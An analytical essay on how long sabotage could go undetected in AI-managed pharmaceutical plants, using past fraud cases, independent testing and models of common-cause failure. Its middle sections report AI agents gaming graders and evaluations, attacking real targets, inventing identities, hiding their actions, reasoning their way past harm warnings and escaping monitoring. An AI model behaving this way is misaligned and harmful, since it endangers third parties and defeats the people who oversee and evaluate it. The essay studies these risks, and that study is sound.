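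The table overstates how much the release tests catch in one respect, because a batch can lose a little of a measured property and still pass. In the control-chart example, lowering the average strength from 100 mg to 98 mg would save 2% of the active ingredient, and only about one batch in 740 would fall below the 95 mg limit. The software would probably exploit that margin too. But an ordinary control chart with a fixed baseline would detect a shift that large after about six batches on average.

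No part of this tablet plant is broken. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. They use a safety engineering method that treats accidents as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any component has failed. The plant has no limit on absorption, and it could not enforce one without measuring absorption. It could still reduce the damage by restricting each setting the software controls to a range that people have already checked, using tests too slow or expensive to run on every batch.

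### Models that aim at the grader

The yield software finds gaps in the tests by trial and error. A language model might instead work out what its grader checks and try to satisfy those checks directly. The grader automatically scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

Whether a model is pursuing the wrong goal is hard to measure, because a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims at the real goal as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred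 honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because it might have disbelieved a claim in its instructions or taken it for a test.

Two copies of a model were given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. One copy believed the grader rewarded finishing, and the other believed it rewarded honesty. With a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's belief about the grader affected its behaviour much more later in training. This effect also grew on average across 14 other coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests more than doubled its tendency to side with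 the grader.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and o3 is an old model, so the percentages don't describe the products companies use. The 9% is also somewhat encouraging, since it means the model mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But a model like that is only as trustworthy as its grader, and in a factory the grader might be the release tests and the yield figure. Such a model could also adapt faster than the yield software, which adjusts to a new test only after batches start to fail. A language model that can read the specification could adjust on the day the plant adds the test.

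Simpler cheating is common. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic document about a Claude Mythos model that obtained a task's answers without permission and then took care to keep its score from looking suspicious. Cheating by an automated system may therefore be harder to spot than Ranbaxy's copied data.

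### The AISI incident of July 2026

UK AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models to test how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. In 10 of the runs, according to its *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs.

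In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer, and when someone challenged the code, it tried to hide what it had done. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but thought that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

The deception was deliberate, but there is no sign that Mythos 5 had a plan of its own. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and UK AISI thinks it was trying to complete the task. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete as intended. The mistake doesn't fully explain the misconduct, because some of it happened in runs without the mistake.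 Still, a plant manager who gave an AI agent an unrealistic yield target would create similar pressure.

AISI, an institute whose job is to study these models, took up to three days to detect the misconduct. It began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. So a plant that runs several copies of one model can't assume they will act independently.

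Anthropic took much longer to detect one of its own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, while staff were gathering files for an outside review, although Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months.

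Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan had flagged, so the same flaw could cause both the sabotage and the failure to detect it.

### Whether Mythos 5 knew that its target was real

In its written reasoning during the attack, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as a simulated character. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by starting from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation without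 internet access, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. Its behaviour did not change, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where their own answers described the attack as harmful, though for some of them this mismatch between answers and behaviour depended on how the question was worded.

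The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. It often gave poor reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a project file that any human programmer with an AI assistant might have. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the attack continue, whereas honest mistakes would probably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion.

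A company could ask an AI agent whether it would release a weak batch and get the right answer, but learn little about what the agent would do during a difficult production run. Reading the agent's reasoning may not help either. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's bad reasoning seemed to justify its actions.

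### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic became more openly critical of its models as it investigated. Its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In October, the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

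AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. The cause might be improved training, or newer models might more often realise that they are in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that test awareness explains part of the good result for Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test. Not all newer models have improved. In September UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

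Drug companies have a practical interest in this dispute, because they rely on tests to decide whether a system is fit to use.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

In February 2026, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* makes four claims in support:

- The company's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with consistent, dangerous goals.
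- Its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from those tests.
- Opus 4.6 was not good enough at long-term plans, or at reasoning without leaving a trace, to do great harm under monitoring.

Anthropic supports the first claim with its attempts to deliberately create badly behaved models. Most of these models misbehaved inconsistently or readily admitted to lying when pressed, and it took heavy-handed training to produce one that kept a hidden goal. This is a good reason to doubt that a patient, secretive saboteur would arise by accident. Anthropic also thought it very unlikely that a model acting only in ways that stay unnoticed for many months would appear without earlier failures as a warning. In AISI's own tests, reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage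 of safety research by four leading models and confirmed no instances.

The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's case in March and agreed with the overall rating, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It mainly objected that Anthropic's tests might not be sensitive enough, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

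The January break-in that Anthropic discovered in August involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in a test rather than in public use, so it does not contradict what METR wrote. But neither Anthropic nor METR could take it into account, and the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence when incidents can take seven months to find.

The "very low" rating also doesn't cover factories. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines sabotage as tampering that raises the risk of a future catastrophe, so a slightly weak blood-pressure tablet would not count. The eight ways the report considers in detail mostly concern AI research and development, and none involves a factory. The third and fourth claims depend on what Opus 4.6 could not do, and Anthropic has built more capable models since. The report also calls sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely do important technical work with very little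 human oversight, though the likelihood would still depend on the models' goals and on monitoring.

### From software to factories

Most of this evidence concerns language models that plan and act over many steps. A model that detects glass in photographs of vials doesn't make plans, so it can't decide to sabotage anything. Software that controls a tablet press has far fewer options than Mythos 5 had. It can change a few settings within fixed limits, and the plant has no reason to connect it to the internet. In its current form, the draft Annex 22 would also keep language models out of critical decisions.

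The evidence applies much better to AI agents that review batch records, investigate deviations or sort complaints, because they read files, write reports and try to finish a task, as the tested models did. If such an agent were scored on how quickly it closed investigations, it might learn to find innocent explanations for faults, much as Mythos 5 found reasons to think the maintainer was simulated.

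A factory would also be slower to correct an AI system's bad behaviour. Faulty code often fails within minutes, but it may take a year or more to discover that a tablet loses strength too early. By then, the system might have made hundreds of further changes.

The yield problem seems the most likely of the three routes in a plant today. It needs only a target and an unmeasured property, and it can happen with quite simple software. Sabotage by a person who corrupts the system has clear precedents, but it requires someone with a motive and access. The evidence is weakest for an AI system spoiling a product for its own reasons. Mythos 5 did not set out to hurt the maintainer, and Anthropic struggled to produce hidden goals even when it tried. That could change as companies give more capable agents more work with less supervision.

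If an AI agent did sabotage a product, reading its records might not reveal the sabotage. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors did not do significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, and fully identified the specific sabotage in only 17% of cases. The maintainer who stopped Mythos 5 could examine the code directly rather than rely on the agent's account of it.

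## What independent testing would catch

Regulators, hospitals and buyers can test a factory's product instead of relying on the factory's records. A test is independent if neither the maker nor its automated systems control the testers, the instruments or the choice of samples. Most testing by outsiders is only partly independent.

### Four questions about a test

- **Who picks the sample?** A factory that chooses which bottles to send can send good ones.
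- **Who owns the instrument?** This includes its software and the route by which results reach the person who decides. Sapa paid an outside laboratory to test its aluminium, but plant staff altered the report.
- **Who knows the test is coming?** Ranbaxy had almost three months to prepare for the inspection of 2006.
- **Who holds the reference?** A laboratory measures strength by comparing the tablet with a standard of known purity. If the factory supplies a standard labelled 100% pure that is really 95% pure, a tablet with 95 mg of active ingredient will read as 100 mg on an honest laboratory's own instrument.

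Buying the product blind from an ordinary shop resolves the first and third questions. The main drawback is that a fault may come from the shop's hot storeroom rather than the factory.

Europe's official release of vaccines is strong on the second question and weaker on the others. European law lets a country require a government laboratory to check every batch of a vaccine or blood-derived medicine before sale. Keitel explains in *Independent control contributes to ensuring vaccine quality* that the laboratory tests an agreed set of properties and reviews the maker's records, and that all the other countries must accept the result. Laboratories in 12 countries tested more than 4,000 vaccine lots in 2018. Because the laboratories see every batch, they can also track trends with something like a control chart that the maker can't edit.

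But the maker sends the samples and knows that the laboratory will test them. The laboratory may also depend on the maker for the test itself. *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use* (Milne, 2025) describes how official laboratories set up a company's method. They receive procedures, key reagents and reference material, and check that they can run the method, but they don't validate it again. This avoids arguments over whose method is right, but a blind spot in the company's method would probably carry over to the official laboratory as a common-mode failure.

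### Targeted and untargeted tests

A targeted test checks for a named substance and can find tiny amounts of it. An untargeted test checks for any difference from a known good sample, so testers don't have to guess what might be wrong. It could in principle have flagged melamine in milk before anyone thought to look for it.

One common untargeted method shines light on a sample and records how much it absorbs at hundreds of wavelengths. The laboratory does this for many good batches, then calculates how far a new sample lies from them. The calculation allows for measurements that normally rise and fall together. Suppose the absorptions at two wavelengths have a correlation of 0.9, and a new sample is 1.5 SDs high on one and 1.5 low on the other. Neither result is odd by itself. For two measurements x and y, in SDs from their averages, with correlation r, the squared distance is:

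D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Here D² is 45, so the sample is 6.7 units from the centre. If the good batches follow a bell curve, fewer than one in a billion would be that far out.

The University of Kentucky's hospital screens its injectable medicines with light in this way. Robert Lodder, the chemist who runs the programme, has examined hundreds of thousands of samples of about 350 medicines since 2020, according to ProPublica. The hospital set aside about 10% of the medicines for further study after they failed the first screening. Lodder cleared some of them, but was worried enough about 20 to report them to the FDA.

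Untargeted tests that use light absorption usually can't detect a substance that makes up much less than 0.1% of a sample, and the NDMA in valsartan averaged 0.006%. They also need a good sample for comparison. A hospital that built its reference library from heparin it bought in 2007 might have recorded the contaminated drug as normal.

More elaborate chemical fingerprints can help show where an ingredient came from. Europe's official laboratories have published a study sorting samples of tadalafil, an impotence drug, into clusters, according to *Quality & use of medicines* from EDQM, the Council of Europe body that coordinates the laboratories. Such a fingerprint might expose the purchasing manager who secretly switched to an unapproved supplier, even if the substitute met the specification.

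Retained samples let a laboratory run tests that nobody had thought of when the factory made the batch, as companies did with their stored heparin in 2008. But the factory normally chooses these samples and keeps them on its own premises, so a regulator that wanted independent evidence would need to buy some of the product and store it elsewhere.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. Regulators ran that test in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds with its driven wheels on rollers. The software checked readings such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, it switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the engine emitted far more nitrogen oxides,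 which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on real roads. The group expected American diesels to be clean, because US limits were strict, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In 2013 the engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the limit on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory.

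The university's results came out in May 2014, nearly six years after the first cars went on sale. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled about half a million cars for a software update, but the regulator still found high emissions in further tests. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to block its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

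The California laboratory chose its own instruments and standards, so it did well on two of the four questions. It failed on the third because its test followed a published pattern that software could recognise. The road test used only three cars, but it worked because the fault was in every affected car and was large enough to be unmistakable.

### Ranitidine

In September 2019 Valisure, a private laboratory and online pharmacy in Connecticut, told the FDA that ranitidine, a popular heartburn medicine, contained NDMA. It reported more than 3 million nanograms (billionths of a gram) in a single tablet, when the acceptable daily amount was 96 nanograms.

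The figure was much too high because Valisure's method created NDMA during the test. It heated the sample to 130°C, and ranitidine molecules contain both of the chemical groups that form NDMA when they break down. Valisure had followed a method that the FDA published for valsartan, which doesn't break down in this way. Valisure recognised that heat might be a problem, so it also tried a cooler test in simulated stomach fluid and found NDMA after adding a lot of nitrite. The FDA objected to both tests. Using its own method, which did not heat the sample, it found thousands of times less NDMA, though some tablets were still above the daily limit. No NDMA formed in the FDA's version of the stomach test.

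The FDA nevertheless asked companies to withdraw all ranitidine in April 2020. Its further tests had shown that NDMA built up in the tablets over time, and faster in warm storage, so a tablet could be acceptable when it left the factory but not when a patient took it. Valisure was badly wrong about the amount but right that the molecule was unstable. In a later FDA trial with 18 volunteers, ranitidine did not raise the amount of NDMA in their urine. This is evidence against the drug forming much NDMA inside the body, but it does not affect the finding about storage.

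Americans had been taking ranitidine since 1983, about 36 years before the alarm was raised. Nobody can tell how much NDMA was in tablets made in 1990, because the factories' reserve samples no longer exist. Release tests on fresh tablets could easily have missed the problem even if they had checked for NDMA.

### Horsemeat

The Food Safety Authority of Ireland bought 27 beef burger products from shops in late 2012 and had their DNA tested. Ten contained horse and 23 contained pig. Nine of the ten contained very little horse, which might have come from badly cleaned equipment. The tenth, a cheap supermarket burger, contained about 29% as much horse as beef. The authority repeated the tests and had a second laboratory confirm the results before announcing them on 15 January 2013, about two months after it bought the burgers.

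European countries then ran 4,144 tests for horse DNA in products sold as beef, and 193, or 4.7%, were positive. No one knows when the practice began. A Dutch trader who later went to prison had sold horse as beef in 2011 and 2012, so some traders had probably been doing so for about two years before the Irish announcement, and perhaps much longer. The meat was cheap, tasted much like beef, and did not make people ill.

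The DNA test copies a stretch of DNA that only one species has, so the laboratory had to decide to look for horse. British authorities had last done so in 2003. Detection was delayed because hardly anyone had tested for horse, even though the method was already available and an ordinary shopper could have bought the sample.

### How many medicines regulators test

The FDA reported fewer than 650 tests in its quality surveillance programme between 2018 and 2024, and just over 50 in 2024, the latest year with data. ProPublica calculated these totals from the agency's published results, which leave out tests of hand sanitisers and some other work. *Pharmaceutical Industry* gives a much larger count, 3,861 samples between 2017 and fiscal 2021, because it includes tests aimed at particular problems, such as methanol in hand sanitiser.

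European laboratories test more. Denmark's figures come from the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026), and the other European figures come from EDQM's review of 2023.

| Programme | Amount of testing | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| US quality surveillance, 2018–2024 | Fewer than 650 tests | About 6% |
| Medicines approved by European countries, 2023 | About 1,300 products | 3.4% |
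| Medicines approved for the whole EU, 2023 | 38 human and 6 veterinary medicines scheduled | One result outside the specification by the end of the year |
| Denmark, 2025 | 229 finished medicines | None in laboratory analysis |
| European vaccines and blood products, 2023 | About 11,900 batches | No rate given |

The failure rates are not directly comparable. In Denmark, 61.8% of controls in 2025 were "Not OK", but most of the faults were in the labels and the rest were mainly in the documents. Some medicines had only their labels or documents checked.

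Except for vaccines and blood products, these numbers are small compared with the number of batches sold. The FDA's catalogue contains 18,815 approved applications for medicines, plus 141,664 products that need no application. If 50 tests a year were spread evenly over the approved medicines alone, each would be tested about once every 375 years. The catalogue does not count batches, but if each approved medicine had ten a year, which may well be too low, the FDA would be testing about one batch in 3,800.

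Regulators try to improve these odds by choosing what to test. The Danish agency's computer model ranks medicines by time since the last check, amount used, complaints and earlier findings. FDA's *Drug Quality Sampling and Testing (DQST)* (2015) describes a committee that chose from recommendations by the agency's offices, based on intelligence and consumer complaints. These methods are good for finding known kinds of problems but less useful against sabotage that has produced no complaints, especially at a factory with a clean record.

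Under those instructions, investigators collect one lot of each product from the manufacturer, a wholesaler, a pharmacy or the dock. They also collect the company's test methods, specifications and reference standards. Passing an FDA test can therefore mean that a batch met the company's specification when tested by the company's method.

This may partly explain why ProPublica found problems that the FDA had not. The news organisation had Valisure test 11 samples of three common medicines. One version of the antidepressant bupropion and one of the heart drug metoprolol dissolved more slowly than the brand-name tablets. The FDA had reported seven tests of bupropion and two of metoprolol since 2018, and all had passed. A tablet can dissolve within its own specification and still differ from the brand. The FDA may also have tested other manufacturers or lots.

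An earlier dispute over bupropion took years to resolve. Joe Graedon, a patient advocate, had a generic version tested, found that it dissolved too fast, and in 2007 urged the FDA to act. In 2012, after sponsoring its own study, the agency announced that the product was not equivalent to the brand-name drug.

Janet Woodcock, who ran drug safety at the FDA for many years, told ProPublica that training and better manufacturing are appropriate ways to maintain quality, but random testing is not. For ordinary defects, some evidence supports her. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* counts 188 confirmed quality defects in EU-approved medicines in 2023, while the testing programme for those medicines found only one bad result that year. Manufacturers must report such defects, and evidently they report many. But this argument relies on manufacturers looking for faults and reporting them honestly. If the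 system that runs a factory's checks also causes the fault, the manufacturer may never report it, and outside testing becomes much more valuable.

Companies that import medicines into the European Union from countries such as India and China must have every batch retested in a laboratory in the EU. The laboratory works for a company, not the government, and normally tests against the same specification, but a factory's AI system could not alter the laboratory's instruments. Retesting would probably have caught a medicine as substandard as Sapa's metal, but not the contaminated heparin.

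### Which sabotage each test would reveal

The table gives rough judgements for a single bad batch that an outside laboratory has bought and tested once. "None" means the test doesn't measure anything the fault changes. The targeted column assumes somebody has named the right substance to test for. Otherwise, a targeted test would find nothing in any row.

| Kind of sabotage | Repeat of the release tests | Targeted test | Untargeted comparison | Release tests on stock near expiry | Main reason |
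|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong substance, in bulk | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | It can leave the specified properties unchanged but alters the overall composition |
| Strength well below the limit | Likely | None | Likely | Likely | Ordinary tests measure strength directly |
| Rare defective units | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | The sample probably contains none |
| Slow-acting impurity, in traces | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only a test made for it is sensitive enough |
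| Early ageing | None | None | Unlikely | Likely | Fresh tablets are still good |
| Falsified record of a failed test | Likely | None | Unlikely | Likely | The product will probably fail the same test again |

Together, the targeted, untargeted and old-stock tests cover every row except rare defective units. The FDA's instructions call for 48 units in a sterility check. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, the sampling formula gives a check of that size only about a 5% chance of including one. Better chemistry would not help much with that, but examining every vial, as Lodder aims to do, would help, provided the contamination changes the light the vial absorbs.

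Independent testing would likely catch low strength only if the loss is large. A single retest would almost never reveal that tablets contain 98 mg instead of 100 mg, and quantity reconciliation would probably miss the difference too.

If staff never ran the test but the batch happened to be sound, the tablets would pass a retest, and only the raw data would reveal that anyone had lied.

### Sabotage that reacts to a test

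Emergent sabotage doesn't change when someone tests for it. The over-tuned tablet press makes every batch the same way, so its tablets are absorbed poorly whether a patient takes them or the factory or a regulator tests them. Even an announced test on samples the factory chose would find the fault, as long as it measured absorption.

A saboteur may adapt to independent testing. Software in a car can change how the car behaves during a laboratory test, but a tablet cannot change how it behaves when tested, so anyone who sabotages tablets has to plan for the tests before the tablets ship. The simplest way is to keep bad batches away from the testers. Suppose an AI system weakens half the batches and also selects the samples for an official laboratory. The laboratory could test five batches a year for a century without finding a weak one. If it bought samples from five random batches in shops,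 it would very probably find a weak one in the first year, just as a random check of Bradken's castings would have found bad steel.

A saboteur that learned the laboratory's buying habits could still send good batches to the shops the laboratory uses. The laboratory can make this harder by varying where, when and how it buys, and by keeping the plan off any system the factory can read. It should also vary its tests.

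Emergent sabotage can get around a test too, but only once the outside laboratory's results become part of the software's target. The factory can avoid this by fixing the fault directly and keeping at least some outside results out of the data the software learns from.

### Costs and false alarms

Some of this testing is cheap. Lodder's programme cost less than 0.01% of the hospital pharmacy's drug budget, and the road tests that exposed Volkswagen cost less than $100,000. Full laboratory analysis takes much more labour. Denmark's official laboratory had the equivalent of 32 full-time staff in 2025, when it checked 229 medicines and 42 batches of active ingredient, though they also had other duties.

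False alarms may cost more than the tests. Suppose one batch in 1,000 is bad, and a screening test catches every bad batch but also flags 1% of good ones. Among 100,000 batches, it would flag 100 bad ones and 999 good ones, so ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Checking the flagged batches with a second test that has the same error rate would cut the false alarms to about ten, but only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Repeating Valisure's high-temperature test on ranitidine, for example, would have produced the same wrong result every time.

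Laboratories make mistakes with approved methods too. In 2025 the Danish Medicines Agency's laboratory got an unacceptable result for particle contamination in a test of its own proficiency, and an acceptable one after investigating.

FDA officials have criticised outside laboratories that don't use methods from the US Pharmacopeia (the official book of drug standards) or comparable ones, according to Generics Bulletin's *Non-Compendial Product Quality Screening Draws US FDA's Criticism*. In 2023, the agency also objected to the Defense Department's plan to have Valisure test medicines for the military. According to ProPublica, one official warned that the department's concerns could undermine confidence in the drug supply. The agency also cited its own 2020 study of more than 250 difficult-to-make medicines, which had found no problems.

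The military went ahead and is having roughly 2,000 versions of more than 40 medicines tested. Early results put 10–15% of them at high risk. That is well above the FDA's failure rate of about 6%, but the high-risk group includes medicines that only dissolved differently from better versions, so the figure does not mean that 10–15% failed their specifications.

Ranitidine shows that the FDA's worry about methods is reasonable. An alarm can also lead patients to stop taking a medicine they need, or cause a shortage like the one the agency feared with heparin. But contaminated heparin passed the official tests of its day, so limiting outsiders to official methods would exclude some of the most useful tests. A laboratory could screen with an unusual method, treat any failure as a reason to investigate, and then confirm the result with a validated method that works on a different principle before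 telling patients to stop taking the drug.

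## Estimating how long sabotage could last in an AI-managed plant

Nobody has documented a case of an AI system sabotaging a factory's product, so any estimate of how long such sabotage could last has to start from past frauds and accidents. It then has to allow for one AI system running several checks that used to be separate.

### The cases side by side

The table ranks 14 cases by detection lag, but many of the starting dates are uncertain. Gossner and colleagues, for example, could not establish when the melamine contamination began. For Ranbaxy, Sapa and Bradken, the lag runs from the earliest known falsification, because nobody has traced when the first affected product came into use.

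| Case | Start | First alarm | Detection lag | What raised the alarm | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldrif syrup, India | August 2025 | September 2025 | About 5 weeks | Children with kidney failure | Quick |
| Syrups in The Gambia | June 2022 | July 2022 about the illness, September 2022 about the syrups | Up to 5 or 11 weeks | Children with kidney failure | Quick |
| Lead in applesauce | November 2022 | October 2023 | Almost a year | Routine blood tests | Slow |
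| Heparin | Perhaps late 2006 | January 2008 | Probably over a year | Reactions during dialysis | Quick |
| Gentamicin for horses | 2014 or 2015 | November 2015 | Up to 17 months | Vets' reports | Quick |
| Melamine in milk | Perhaps 2006 | December 2007 | 1–2 years | Complaints about sick infants | Slow |
| Horsemeat | 2011 or earlier | January 2013 | About 2 years or more | A food agency's DNA tests | None known |
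| Ranbaxy | About 2000 | 2004 | About 4 years | Inspectors who saw identical results | Unknown |
| Volkswagen diesels | 2008 | May 2014 | Nearly 6 years | Independent road tests | Slow |
| Valsartan | July 2012 | June 2018 | About 6 years | A customer's laboratory test | Slow |
| Courtney's diluted drugs | Early 1990s | 2001 | Most of a decade | A salesman who compared quantities | Hidden by the disease |
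| Sapa aluminium | 1996 | About 2006 inside the company, 2013 outside | 10 or 17 years | A curious employee; then lost satellites | Rare but sudden |
| Bradken steel | 1985 | 2017 | 32 years | A successor who read old test cards | None known |
| Ranitidine | 1983 | 2019 | Up to 36 years | A private laboratory | Slow, if any |

All four cases with quick harm came to light within about a year and a half. The others took from almost a year to several decades. None of the 14 was discovered through the maker's release tests, but the table would be unlikely to include such a case, because a batch that fails its release test normally never goes on sale and so has no detection lag.

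### What the table leaves out

The median lag in the table, about three years, is a poor estimate of the typical lag because the table favours famous cases and can include only problems that somebody discovered. Leaving out undiscovered problems makes detection look faster than it is, possibly by a lot.

Suppose companies have started hidden frauds at a steady rate over the past 20 years. Each fraud has the same chance of discovery every year and lasts 10 years on average. Investigators would know about 57% of them by now, and the known ones would have lasted an average of 4.8 years. That is less than half the true average, because many of the longer frauds would still be hidden.

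If inspectors catch a tenth of some kind of fraud, multiplying the number of cases they have caught by ten gives a rough total. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) explains that this correction fails for errors in research papers because no multiplier can recover a kind of error that nobody ever catches. Of 100 errors planted in papers for that benchmark, every AI reviewer missed the same seven, including the removal of one paper's statements about pre-registration (a plan of the analysis that researchers publish in advance).

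Those seven could be counted only because they had been inserted deliberately. A plant could likewise add known bad samples to its inspection line without telling the system that runs it. This would measure how often the checks miss those particular faults, provided the system could not recognise the added samples.

### Adding up the chances of detection

A simple model shows how separate checks combine. It gives each means of detection a constant yearly rate, r, so that a check with a rate of 2 would take half a year on average to find the fault. The chance that this check has found nothing after t years is e^(−rt). If the checks work independently, the chance that none of them has found anything is the product of these terms:

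chance of no alarm by time t = e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + …)t)

The rates therefore add, and the mean delay in years is 1 divided by their total. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Means of detection | Invented rate per year | Mean delay if it worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| In-house tests | 2 | 6 months |
| Process monitoring | 1 | 1 year |
| Record review | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Reports of harm | 0.3 | 3.3 years |
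| Outside testing | 0.1 | 10 years |

The rates add up to 3.9 per year, which gives a mean delay of about 3 months. If one AI system runs the first three checks and they all fail together, the total drops to 0.4 per year and the mean delay rises to 2.5 years. If the harm is also too slow for anyone to report, only outside testing is left, and the mean delay is 10 years. About one in 20 cases would last more than three times the mean, or 30 years in the slowest example.

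In this model, outside testing matters mainly when the in-house checks fail. Doubling its rate would shorten the three-month delay by only about two days while those checks work, but would cut the ten-year delay to five years if they failed. A manager who judged outside tests by how often they found something new might well cancel them, and would probably not notice any difference until the in-house checks failed.

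The model also assumes that the rates are known, and uncertainty about them makes long delays more likely. Suppose the remaining rate is 0.7 in half of all plants and 0.1 in the other half. The average rate is still 0.4, but the average delay is 5.7 years instead of 2.5, because the delay in the poorly watched plants averages 10 years.

Real rates also change over time. Barrett and colleagues point out that safety methods designed around component failures work best when a system's behaviour is fixed, whereas AI systems can learn and adapt. An AI system that learned what an outside laboratory tests for could push the laboratory's detection rate towards zero as well.

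### How often checks fail together

The increase from 3 months to 2.5 years comes entirely from the assumption that three checks fail together. This is a common-mode failure, which reliability engineers usually call a common-cause failure. They have measured how often it happens to pumps, valves and other equipment that plants install in multiples so that one can fail safely.

The usual measure of common-cause failure is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables the rest of its group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1–10% for well-designed equipment, and higher values where components share their design, surroundings or maintenance.

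US nuclear plants do well on a similar measure. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports that in data from 1997 to 2015, about 2% of failures in pairs of components disabled both. The figure for 1991 to 2005 was 4%. In groups of three, about 0.5% of failures disabled all three.

Other industries may underestimate their rates of shared failures. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They concentrated on dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had not detected, so their data are especially relevant to hidden faults. They recommended beta factors of 11–20%, compared with 5–7% in a standard industry handbook. Some installations had no shared failures in a given type of equipment and others had many, so an average may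 be a poor guide to any one plant.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear plants, describes a rating scheme that gives the worst designs a beta factor of 30%. All these figures depend on limited data. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains that companies often record failures one component at a time, and that failures of more than two components at once are rare.

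The beta factor can be added to the model as the chance that process monitoring and record review cannot detect a fault, given that the in-house tests cannot. Otherwise, those two checks detect it at their invented rates.

| Beta factor | Where the figure comes from | Mean delay, quick harm | Mean delay, slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|
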